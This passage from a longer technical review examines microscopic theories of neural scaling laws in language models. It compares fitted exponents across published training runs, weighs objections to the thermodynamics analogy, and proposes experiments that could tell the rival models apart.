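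Of the microscopic theories, this one comes closest to universality in the physicist's sense. Liu and Gore propose that current language models belong to a universality class, in which changes to the data change the constants but not the exponents. Liu compares a linear model to a basket that holds a limited number of bricks, and a language model to a bottle that has room for a whole mixture of gases but fills at a rate set by a valve, which represents softmax. A different architecture could therefore change the exponents. Liu's most optimistic estimate is that the excess loss would fall as C^(-1/2) if each layer did a different part of the computation and the output step avoided sharply peaked distributions.

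Most of the evidence for this theory comes from one group of collaborators, and the results of Barkeshli and colleagues fit it only partly. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained on each text once, so the theory predicts an α_D of about 1/3. On natural language, four-layer networks came close to this, at 0.36, but two-layer networks gave 0.41 to 0.51. Two-layer networks gave 0.75 on the random graph of 8,192 nodes. They kept the number of layers fixed within each series of networks and included the embeddings in N, so N grew faster than m but more slowly than m². The 1/m law then implies an α_N between 0.5 and 1. The exponents for the walks based on token pairs fall in this range, but those for natural language, 0.35 to 0.51, are near or below the bottom of it.

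Two-layer networks may be too small for the formula to apply, and a walk with 13 equally likely next steps may not be peaked enough. Even so, α_N halved when only the text changed, which should not happen within a single universality class. Liu and Gore accept that their hypothesis needs more verification and that other classes may exist. To make the hypothesis testable, they would have to specify in advance which networks and texts belong to their class.

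## The case against the analogy, and the replies

Liu and Gore's hypothesis of a single universality class depends on whether scaling exponents are close to one third. A sceptic can object that nobody has measured an exponent reliably enough to tell, and that the laws the theories are meant to explain are only curves that researchers chose to fit to their data.

### The laws are only fits

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a simpler formula than that of Kaplan and colleagues:

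L(N,D) = L_∞ + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

L_∞ is the loss floor, and A and B are constants. The formula is additive, so too few parameters and too little data each add a separate amount to the loss. The exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, several times larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues. DeepMind recommended growing the model and the dataset at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended growing the dataset more slowly than the model.

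Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of these models from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, which raised the exponent for data to 0.37. DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. DeepMind's confidence interval for one exponent was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the extraction and fit more precisely and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one.

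The additive form is also in doubt. It implies that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on 404 training runs from the Farseer family and found that extra parameters generally help more when data are plentiful. They therefore raised the sum to a power, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done:

L(N,D) = L_∞ + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^k

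When k is 1, this is the additive formula. When N is the bottleneck, the excess loss falls as N^(-pk), so the product pk corresponds to α_N, and qk corresponds to α_D. The table gives these products for the coupled fits.

| Training runs | Formula | Floor | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Coupled | None | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Additive | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| DeepMind, refitted in 2024 | Additive | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
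| Meta, 2026 | Additive | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Meta, 2026 | Coupled | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Farseer | Additive | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Farseer | Coupled | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On the same training runs, adding one constant to the formula lowers the exponents by between a third and a half. The coupled formula also predicted better for three Meta models larger than any in the fit, with an average error of 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the additive formula. Its advantage was slight for the largest Farseer models, and on DeepMind's data the coupling was weak and made little difference. Videau and colleagues warn that a k below 1 and a high floor both flatten the curve, and that none of their models is large enough for them to tell the two apart.

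The floor accounts for much of the gap between the exponents of 2020 and 2022. On logarithmic axes, the total loss in the refitted DeepMind formula, floor included, has an average slope of 0.080 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters if data is unlimited. If parameters are unlimited instead, the slope is 0.103 between 1 and 10 billion tokens. Both are close to the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found without fitting a floor. Over the range they studied, an exponent of 0.08 without a floor and one of 0.35 with a floor can describe nearly the same curve. Between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, however, the slope of the refitted formula is only 0.009.

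*On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* reports a similar effect in the Pythia models, where adding a floor nearly doubled α_N and reduced the squared error almost tenfold. The same paper attributes most of the conflicting advice on model size to differences in how parameters are counted. Using two-layer Transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues came close to DeepMind's recommendation when they included the embeddings in N, and close to Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation when they excluded them.

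Even researchers who agree on the data and the formula can reach very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and fitted the additive formula by the standard method. They then looked for other values of its five constants that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run. The compute that these alternatives predicted for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard method's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

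Another popular method trains models of several sizes with the same compute and fits a parabola to their losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to noise-free data generated from DeepMind's formula. The method recovered the exponents but slightly misestimated the best model size. On real data from Meta's Llama 3 models, it recommended about 60 per cent more training text than a direct fit of the formula did.

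Readers often can't check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 gave a quantitative scaling law but only 28 described how they fitted their curves. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50.

Some researchers no longer use a single exponent. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) let the exponent change at several break points and allow the loss to rise again, for example when a model overfits. They report much more accurate extrapolation than with the additive formula. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) also found that a power law with a break best described how loss depends on data, although each of its curves had only seven points. A formula with enough breaks can fit almost any curve. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the break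 positions in an earlier version of the formula are fitted, not predicted.

The best reply is that a regularity can exist even when its constants are uncertain. In the two-layer networks that Barkeshli and colleagues trained on natural language, the best exponential curve had a squared error 11 times larger than the best power law for model size and 53 times larger for data. The disputes also had identifiable causes. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected DeepMind's fit, it agreed with the other two DeepMind methods on about 20 tokens per parameter. When Czech and colleagues removed badly placed measurements from the Llama 3 data, the parabola method and the direct fit nearly agreed as well. The ideal gas law is also an approximation, and van der Waals improved it while still explaining gases by their molecules.

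The objection does defeat the common practice of supporting a theory by quoting a single matching exponent, because a predicted α_N of 0.08, 0.2 or 0.35 would each roughly agree with some published fit. It is safer to predict the measured losses directly, as Karkada and colleagues did for kernel regression, or to test whole families of curves, as in the scaling collapse by Cagnetta and colleagues.

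### Power laws in, power laws out

Even if the power law is real, a model that assumes a power law in the data seems only to replace the question of why the network follows one with the question of why the data does. Deriving pV = nkT from molecules bouncing in a box taught physicists something because the law isn't apparent in the assumptions. In the spectral and quantization models, the answer is easy to see in the assumption. The random-walk experiment of Barkeshli and colleagues strengthens the objection, because it suggests that a scaling law can arise without heavy-tailed data.

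Defenders reply that the models also produce results that nobody built into them, such as the plateau. One of the simpler models that Maloney and colleagues solved had the power law in D but no plateau, so the power law alone doesn't guarantee one.

The joint dependence on N and D is a better test than the plateaus, which the additive formula also predicts. The formula of Maloney and colleagues, L_0(1/N + 1/D)^α, is a special case of the coupled formula with p = q = 1, k = α and a floor of zero. When α is below 1, it implies that extra parameters help more when data are plentiful, which is the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured. Maloney and colleagues made no assumption about this interaction. But in the fits to the full sets of Meta and Farseer runs, p and q were between 0.32 and 0.73, well below 1. The solvable model therefore predicts the direction of the interaction but not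 its exact form.

The breakdown that the model predicts near the latent dimension M is more distinctive still, but it remains untested.

There is also some evidence that heavy tails make scaling laws cleaner, even if they aren't necessary. The clearest power laws in the study by Barkeshli and colleagues came from walks based on the frequencies of real token pairs, which are heavy-tailed. For these walks, the squared error of the exponential fit was 56 times that of the power-law fit for model size and about 390 times for data, compared with 7 and 24 times on the random graph. But the graph in which a few nodes had very many links showed no such improvement, so the cause may be some other property of the token pairs.

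The charge of circularity doesn't apply to every theory. The accounts based on smooth surfaces and on overlapping vectors assume no power law in the data, and Cagnetta and colleagues combine two measured power laws to derive an exponent that differs from both of the measured ones. The charge is strongest against the simplest spectral model, whose exponent comes directly from the spectrum.

### Too many models give the same curve

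Models based on components of variance, smooth surfaces, discrete skills, overlapping vectors or averages over layers can all produce a power law. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a fitted power law summarises a regime but "does not identify the mechanism by itself". Similarly, if five incompatible theories of matter had all implied Boyle's law, Boyle's measurements couldn't have favoured the molecular theory over the other four.

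Defenders of the analogy can answer by appealing to universality. Models in the same universality class share critical exponents, so a physicist can calculate an exponent from whichever model is easiest to solve. If the same holds for neural scaling laws, it matters little for the exponent whether the true components are skills or directions of variance.

Simon and colleagues collect evidence that different networks do end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although the degree of similarity depends on the measure. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and so should have a simple explanation.

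However, this evidence concerns what networks learn, not how fast they improve. Universality requires the exponents to match as well as the form of the law. Two systems with unrelated exponents would share only a power-law form, which is very common.

Measured scaling exponents appear to vary with the dataset. Czech and colleagues report that the ratio of α_D to α_N is about 0.97 for Llama 3, 1.56 for a model of mixed speech and text, and 1.91 for another multimodal model. The solvable model of Maloney and colleagues requires a ratio of exactly 1, while the quantization model requires 1/(1+α), which is always below 1. The two therefore don't belong to the same class, even though each can produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

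Varying exponents don't rule out universality altogether. A few physical systems, such as Rodney Baxter's eight-vertex model, have critical exponents that change continuously with the strength of an interaction. But a theory of such systems needs a rule for calculating the exponent from a few measurable properties. Theorists of scaling laws have proposed several conflicting rules, so it matters again which microscopic picture is right.

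Liu and Gore avoid this problem by arguing that well-trained language models do share the same exponents. The existing fits can settle little. Liu and Gore's formula, with its exponents fixed at one third, describes the Farseer models well, but so does the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues, with exponents of 0.13 and 0.16. The two formulas can't both be right about much larger models.

### No equilibrium and no energy

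A gas left alone reaches equilibrium, where a few quantities such as energy and volume determine its pressure. Developers usually stop training a large language model when the budget runs out, before it reaches equilibrium. Training also has no conserved quantity that corresponds to energy, and the loss falls throughout.

Some quantities do stay constant during training. In a network of ReLUs, doubling the weights that enter a unit and halving the weights that leave it doesn't change the output. Because of this symmetry, the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays fixed under idealised training with infinitely small steps. Simon and colleagues connect such results to Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation laws of physics from symmetries. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, so these quantities change slightly and predictably.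 But they don't determine the loss the way energy and volume determine the pressure of a gas.

A better reply is that a microscopic explanation doesn't need energy or equilibrium, so the objection applies only if we take the thermodynamic vocabulary literally. Percolation has no energy or equilibrium, but physicists can still derive its critical exponents.

The disagreement over constituents is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among their open problems, and the theories of scaling laws use different basic units. Physicists who used the kinetic theory agreed that they were counting molecules, even though they might have been wrong about them.

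### Engineers can change the system

One objection to the analogy is that engineers constantly redesign neural networks, whereas nitrogen molecules are fixed by nature. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the trained model as critically sensitive to the architecture, starting weights, training algorithm and learning rate. A sceptic may therefore suspect that scaling laws describe current engineering habits and not anything fundamental about learning.

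The choice of training data is one example. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied a perceptron that learns to imitate another perceptron. When it trains on D random examples, its error eventually falls as 1/D, because most new examples are far from the boundary between the two classes and the learner already classifies them correctly. Sorscher and colleagues therefore ranked a pool of examples by distance from the boundary and kept only the closest.

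Keeping a fixed fraction of the pool made the error fall exponentially at first, but it then returned to the 1/D law. Keeping a smaller fraction as the pool grew made the error fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. When data were scarce, however, keeping the easy examples, which lie far from the boundary, worked better because the learner needed the rough outline of the task before the details.

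Experiments supported both predictions. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the best choice between easy and hard examples switched as predicted. With well-chosen subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, the error of residual networks fell faster than a power law. The main practical difficulty was ranking the examples, since most of the ten existing methods tested on ImageNet performed poorly.

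This result counts against the claim that the power law is unavoidable, but it supports the microscopic approach. Derivations of scaling laws usually assume random examples. Sorscher and colleagues dropped that assumption and correctly predicted what would happen, using the replica method from statistical mechanics.

Pruning's advantage also depends on having a larger pool of data to select from. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could defeat the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The usual resolution is that the sorting increases entropy elsewhere. Pruning similarly shifts the burden to data collection. A model can hardly learn more from a selection than from the whole pool, and in the perceptron model, training on the whole pool reduces the error only as 1/D, where D is the pool's size. For the error to fall exponentially with the number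 of examples kept, the pool therefore has to grow exponentially. Pruning can greatly reduce the amount of training, but the power law still holds for the amount of data collected.

The studies of language models that Li and colleagues cite describe data quality as changing the exponents and constants of a power law.

Better algorithms raise a broader version of the objection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important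 resource for AI research. But a scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a fixed recipe, so if most progress comes from changing the recipe, a theory of scaling laws explains the smaller part of that progress.

The history of steam engines suggests a reply. Engineers made the engines far more efficient through better design, but thermodynamics was valuable because it identified a limit that no design could exceed. The nearest counterpart for neural scaling is Dębowski's upper limit on α_D, which follows from the statistics of the text and applies to any learner. A theory that separated what engineers can change from what they can't would be useful even if it explained none of the past year's improvements.

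The strength of the objection depends on whether new algorithms change the exponents or only the constants. Li and colleagues cite an early study in which better architectures changed only the loss floor, and a later one that suggests larger effects. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, different training settings moved α_N from 0.35 to 0.50, which also suggests larger effects. If the exponent depends on the algorithm, a microscopic theory has to describe the algorithm as well as the data.

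### Loss is not capability

Developers want models that can write software or prove theorems, and the loss is only a rough guide to such abilities because it is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary. Suppose that a new skill matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00025 nats. Even the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues has a typical error of about 0.4 per cent, or 0.01 nats at a loss of 2.5, which is forty times as large, so an important skill could appear without visibly changing the loss curve.

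Small improvements in accuracy at each step can also greatly improve performance on a long task. If a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it in 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 60 per cent. Ability can therefore rise suddenly even when loss declines smoothly. Li and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether large models gain new abilities abruptly, and they call forecasting such abilities an open problem.

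Defenders can point out that every macroscopic law leaves out most of what matters about a system. The gas law, for example, doesn't predict whether a gas is poisonous or will burn. Some studies have also found a power-law relation between loss and performance on a particular task, but such relations come from further fits. Among the microscopic accounts, only those based on discrete skills try to explain how a smooth average loss can hide the arrival of particular abilities, and their best evidence comes from artificial tasks.

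Simon and colleagues answer a general form of this objection, that microscopic theories are too detailed to explain a model's high-level behaviour. They distinguish three levels of study: a model's psychology (its capabilities, personality and goals), its biology (the internal mechanisms that interpretability researchers look for) and its physics (the process of learning). They expect all three to be necessary. This is reasonable, but it implies that a complete theory of the loss might explain little about a model's capabilities or goals. The hope that physics will support the other levels, as it does in the natural sciences, still needs evidence.

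### Is a theory of learning worth having?

Simon and colleagues also respond to objections against any theory of deep learning. One objection is that decades of work have failed to produce such a theory. They reply that modern networks are recent and that researchers can now test ideas quickly against many measurements. Another is that solvable models are too primitive to explain large language models. They reply that partial theories can be useful long before a complete one exists. One of their examples is a theory of how to scale the learning rate and starting weights, which lets developers tune a small network and reuse the settings in a much larger one. This theory is useful in practice, but it doesn't explain scaling exponents.

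Others doubt that people should work on such a theory, because they expect AI to understand itself first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from people working with AI, and that human oversight of AI will require theories people can understand. The second reply is a forecast and could soon prove wrong. The objection doesn't affect the analogy, though, because an explanation of scaling laws would be equally good whether people or AI found it.

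The most relevant objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. Most microscopic models of scaling laws are already theories of data, combined with a very simple learner. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary, and they ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns from it. The experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues support this view, because the exponent α_N depended on both the text and the training settings, so neither kind of theory could predict it alone.

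## What sets the exponent: tests that separate the models

Most of the rival models can match a single measured exponent, because each contains a constant that nobody has measured independently. Their predictions differ more on how the exponents relate to one another and on what happens to an exponent when a researcher changes the data, features or architecture.

### How α_N and α_D are related

In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the exponents for model size and data, α_N and α_D, are equal because features and examples are interchangeable in the calculation. The surface theory also predicts equal exponents, each 4/d for a ReLU network, so finding them equal would not single out the spectral model. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues implies that α_D = α_N/(1+α_N), since most new examples repeat skills that the network already has. Superposition alone relates the loss to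 network width and makes no prediction about data. Combined with the one-third law for training time, it predicts that both exponents are 1/3 when width and depth grow in proportion.

The table compares equality and the skill relation with published fits. The last four rows are for the two-layer Transformers in *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*.

| Training runs | Fitted α_N | Fitted α_D | α_D if the exponents are equal | α_D for discrete skills |
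|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| DeepMind, refitted in 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Meta, coupled formula | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Farseer, coupled formula | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Natural language, standard settings | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Natural language, width-adjusted settings | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
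| Walks based on token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

DeepMind's original fit is closer to the skill model, but the corrected fit to the same runs is closer to equal exponents. The correction moved α_D by 0.09, which is the full difference between the two predictions. That difference is α_N²/(1+α_N), so it shrinks quickly as α_N gets smaller, from about 0.5 when α_N is 1 to 0.005 for the OpenAI fit. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted DeepMind's data separately for each model size. After they dropped two outliers, α_D averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.085, so the scatter between model sizes is as large as the difference between the predictions.

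The small networks give cleaner curves, but their results don't consistently favor one model. On natural language, α_D is above α_N with one set of training settings and below it with the other. On the random graph, α_D falls between the two predictions. The exponents for the walks based on token pairs come close to the skill relation, which is plausible because each token pair is a separate fact and some pairs are far more common than others.

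Most of these comparisons have a more basic problem. The spectral model's equality applies to a network trained to convergence on D distinct examples. DeepMind, like Barkeshli and colleagues, trained on each text once, so in their runs D also counts training steps. The simplest spectral model has the same exponent for training time as the skill model, so even precise fits to single-pass runs can't separate the two. OpenAI's joint formula describes repeated training on limited datasets, with early stopping, but its exponents are too small to separate the models.

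A failure of the relation wouldn't rule out discrete skills either. Michaud and colleagues built their parity task from separate skills, and the exponents of the loss still missed their predicted values. The exponent α_N was somewhat below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The mechanism was nevertheless working, since the number of subtasks the network learned grew as D^(1/(1+α)), as the theory requires, once the count included subtasks learned after the point of early stopping.

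Superposition makes the more distinctive prediction that loss should fall as 1/m on almost any text, where m is the width. The two-layer networks trained on natural language with standard settings are a harder test of this than the others. Embeddings make up most of their parameters even at the greatest width, 2,048, which narrows the predicted α_N to between about 0.7 and 1, but the measured value was 0.35. The networks' small depth does not obviously explain the discrepancy, because the fits included a loss floor that should absorb most of the loss due to depth.

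### Features that change during training

Maloney and colleagues solved their model only for fixed features. They propose adding a term in which pairs of weights multiply a second set of features, so that the model's effective features change during training. This term breaks the symmetry between N and D, and they suggest it might produce the unequal exponents Kaplan and colleagues first reported. They did not solve the extended model, and they note that the extra term can raise or lower the loss depending on the data.

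Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a different extension, in which gradient descent adjusts the features as well as the weights on them. They extended their earlier fixed-feature model, whose loss falls with training time as t^-r, where r depends on the spectrum of the data and on how the task is spread over it.

The result depends on the difficulty of the task. If r is greater than 1, the task is easy, and feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent. If r is less than 1, the task is hard, and the exponent rises to

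χ = 2r/(1+r)

An r of 0.9 rises only to 0.95, while an r of 0.1 rises to 0.18. The improvement approaches a factor of two for the hardest tasks.

Fitting a hard task exactly would require infinitely large weights, so the weights keep growing as the model learns weaker and weaker components. In a two-layer model, large weights in one layer speed up learning in the other, and the learning speed grows as t^(1−χ). After time t, the model has therefore made as much progress as a fixed-feature model would in time t^(2−χ). Since the fixed-feature loss falls with exponent r, the loss exponent χ must equal r(2−χ), which gives χ = 2r/(1+r). An easy task needs only finite weights, so the learning speed settles at a constant.

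The change can matter a lot in practice. For the residual networks in the earlier image experiments, r was about 0.075. With fixed features, the compute exponent was 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. The new theory raises the exponent to 0.072, so about 15,000 times more would be enough.

Feature learning doesn't change the exponent for model size, α_N, in this theory, partly because the new features can only be mixtures of the N initial ones. Without that restriction, even a model with a single feature could learn the whole target, and model size would stop mattering. A real network can form features outside the span of its initial ones, so whether feature learning changes α_N in practice remains open.

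To test the time exponent, Bordelon and colleagues trained deep networks on functions of an angle whose k-th harmonic had an amplitude of k^-q. This let them calculate r in advance. It is q − 1/2 for a ReLU network and half that for a network that squares the ReLU's output, so a function with q = 2 is easy for the first network and hard for the second. The formula predicted the measured slopes very accurately for various target and activation functions.

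The formula also worked well on a million synthetic images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the loss followed the predicted slope at first and then fell faster, especially in networks whose features changed quickly. Real datasets usually seem hard in this sense, so fixed-feature theories should underestimate how fast networks improve during training. The experiments used squared error and simple gradient descent, whereas language models train with cross-entropy and adaptive algorithms such as Adam.

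### Two results on shallow networks

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives the skill relation for a network that has to learn its features. The target is a sum of many hidden units, each responding to a different direction of the input. If the squared strength of the p-th unit falls as p^-(1+α), a student network of width m learns roughly the m strongest directions, and the remaining loss falls as m^-α. With a learning rate suited to the number of examples, D, the loss falls as D^(-α/(1+α)).

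Nam and colleagues had obtained the same exponents by assuming that skills are independent. In the network of Ren and colleagues, several student units can move towards the same direction, and they affect one another through the shared loss. The proof shows that this interference is small if the weights start small enough. Once one unit has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error, and the other units learn other directions. The proof also requires a long initial period with almost no improvement in each direction, so it covers only certain kinds of hidden unit.

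They point out that their data exponent matches earlier results for linear models. Feature learning can still make a difference, because those analyses give the linear model the relevant components at the start. A kernel method with fixed, generic features could need vastly more examples to learn the same target, because the number grows with the highest polynomial degree in the units' response instead of the lowest.

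The exponent also depends on how researchers set the learning rate. At a fixed rate, the loss falls with the number of steps t as t^(−2α/(1+α)), an exponent twice the one for data. A researcher who retunes the rate for each training budget has to lower it as the budget grows, because noise in the updates hides weak directions unless the rate is small. For the same network and task with α = 0.6, the exponent is 0.75 at a fixed rate and 0.375 with retuning.

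*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies the weights that minimise the training error plus a weight decay penalty, not how training reaches them. In the simpler of its two networks, each input passes through two weights, a and w, so its coefficient is θ = aw. Weight decay penalises a² + w², and the smallest value of that sum for a given θ is 2|θ|. The network is therefore equivalent to the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it learns which inputs to ignore.

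All the inputs have the same variance, and only the target follows a power law, with squared coefficients proportional to i^-(1+α). With noisy labels and the best amount of weight decay, the error falls as D^(-α/(1+α)), apart from logarithmic factors. The error of a second network, whose units square their inputs, follows the same law with D/d in place of D, where d is the number of inputs. Defilippis and colleagues derived these results from equations that mathematicians have proved only under narrower conditions, but simulations with up to 800 inputs agreed closely with the results.

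Ridge regression would do far worse on these data. It treats all directions alike, so its error falls linearly, as in the simplest model of Maloney and colleagues, instead of as a power law. Feature learning can therefore produce a scaling law on data where fixed features do not. But the theory still assumes the power law in the target, and it doesn't predict α_N because both networks are always large enough to represent the target.

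Weight decay affects the measured exponent much as the learning rate does. If weight decay is fixed at a high value, the error falls with an exponent of 2α/(1+α), twice the best-tuned exponent, but stays above the best-tuned error until the two curves meet. A steeper scaling law can therefore result from poor tuning. If weight decay is too low, double descent reappears as the amount of data grows.

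### The random hierarchy model

To test whether architecture affects the exponent, researchers need data whose structure they know exactly. The random hierarchy model, a layered grammar, generates such data. It starts with one of v symbols and replaces it with one of m equally likely strings of s lower-level symbols. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, continuing through L levels, the last of which is the visible text. The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole dataset, and no two symbols share a string, so each string can come from only one symbol.

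With v = 24, m = 6, s = 2 and L = 4, each text has only 16 tokens, but the grammar can produce about 10 trillion different texts. Suppose the task is to predict the last token from the other 15. A method that compares whole contexts needs a similar training example for each context to predict well, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length. A learner that knows the grammar needs to track only five symbols.

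The six strings that a symbol can produce are synonyms in that they all have the same statistical relation to the rest of the text. A deep network can use correlations to identify these groups of synonyms, represent each group by a single internal symbol, and then repeat the process on those symbols in the next layer. Kernel methods and shallow networks lack the successive layers in which to do this. In their 2026 work on natural text, Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such methods could not learn even simple grammars of this kind.

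Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, calculated how much data a deep network needs. The squared correlation between two symbols falls by a factor of m for every link that separates them in the tree. Using one more level of context adds two links, so it takes m² times as much data before the correlation stands out from sampling noise. In the example, the successive levels require about 7,000, 250,000 and 9 million texts. Each level reduces the loss above its floor by a factor f = m/v^(s−1), here 1/4, and combining the two rates gives

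α_D = log(1/f)/(2 log m)

or 0.39 in the example. This is the formula γ/(2β) from the theory of natural text in another form. The context grows by a factor of s with each level, so entropy falls with context length with exponent γ = log(1/f)/log s, and correlations fall with exponent β = log m/log s.

The calculation describes Transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the text. The grammar uses the same rules at every position of a level, so a convolutional network can learn the rules from the tokens nearest to the answer, where the correlations are strongest, and apply them everywhere. It can then relate the last token to hidden symbols instead of visible strings, so each further level takes m times as much data instead of m² times as much. For this network, the three levels require about 7,000, 41,000 and 250,000 texts, and the exponent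 doubles to 0.77.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by training four-layer Transformers and convolutional networks on new texts at every step. For a grammar with v = 16 and m = 4, the predicted exponents are 0.5 for the Transformer and 1 for the convolutional network, and the measured curves followed these slopes. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent slowed the Transformer's training by a constant factor but did not change the slope of its curve.

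A third kind of network, used as a control, had the same local connections as the convolutional network but separate weights at each position. Its loss fell as fast as the convolutional network's through the first two drops, then followed the Transformer's curve from the third onwards. The convolutional network's better exponent therefore comes from sharing weights, not from processing nearby tokens first.

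This result is the clearest evidence that the data alone do not fix the exponent. It is limited evidence about language, because with four levels the loss falls in only a few steps, and the filters matched the grammar's branches exactly. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* notes that natural data have trees of varying shape and context effects that no tree can describe. Both could remove the advantage of a rigid filter, so the result doesn't imply that convolutional networks would beat Transformers on real text.

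### Whether the results on text and on random walks conflict

Cagnetta and colleagues successfully predicted α_D from power laws in text. This conflicts with the random-walk results of Barkeshli and colleagues only if someone claims that power laws in the data are necessary for neural scaling laws.

In a random walk, the usable context reaches its full length of one token almost at once, and after that all the excess loss comes from imperfect use of that token. The α_D of 0.75 measured on the random graph is therefore δ, the exponent for learning within the context. On text, δ has to exceed the predicted α_D of 0.14 to 0.19. The exponents measured on the random graph and on walks based on real token pairs, where α_D is 0.55, are both consistent with learning this fast.

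The derivation doesn't require power laws in the text, either. Suppose entropy approaches its floor as e^(−n/ζ) and correlations decay as e^(−n/ξ), where n is the distance in tokens and ζ and ξ are constants. The strongest correlation stands out from the noise up to a distance of about (ξ/2) log D. Substituting that distance into the entropy gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−ξ/(2ζ)), which is a power law even though both decays are exponential. The random hierarchy model works the same way if distance is measured in levels of the grammar instead of tokens.

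The measurements on natural language are harder to reconcile. Barkeshli and colleagues found an α_D of 0.41 to 0.51 on educational web pages, about three times the values for TinyStories and WikiText. If β is about 0.9 on those pages too, the formula would require a γ between 0.74 and 0.92, roughly twice the highest value that Lufkin and colleagues measured in books and scientific documents. Barkeshli and colleagues subtracted a floor from their curves and trained on each text once, while Cagnetta and colleagues did neither. These differences may explain the gap, but nobody has measured γ, β and α_D on one corpus with a floor in every fit.

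### Experiments that would discriminate

The relation between α_N and α_D should be tested with repeated data. One could train networks to convergence on fixed datasets of increasing size, using a task whose exponents are large enough for the predictions to differ. The text that Barkeshli and colleagues generated with a one-layer Transformer would be suitable. Its α_N is 0.55, so α_D should be 0.55 if the exponents are equal and 0.35 if the network learns discrete skills. The learning rate and weight decay would have to be retuned at each size because they substantially shift the exponents of shallow networks.

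One could test the role of correlations by cutting a corpus into blocks of 16 tokens and shuffling the blocks. This would preserve word frequencies and the text within each block. According to the theory of text statistics, the loss should first follow the original curve. Once the usable context reaches the block length, longer context should stop helping, and the loss should quickly settle at a higher floor. A skill model would predict little change in the exponent, because most facts and short patterns would keep their frequencies. If the network sets the exponent, shuffling could change the constants but not the exponent.

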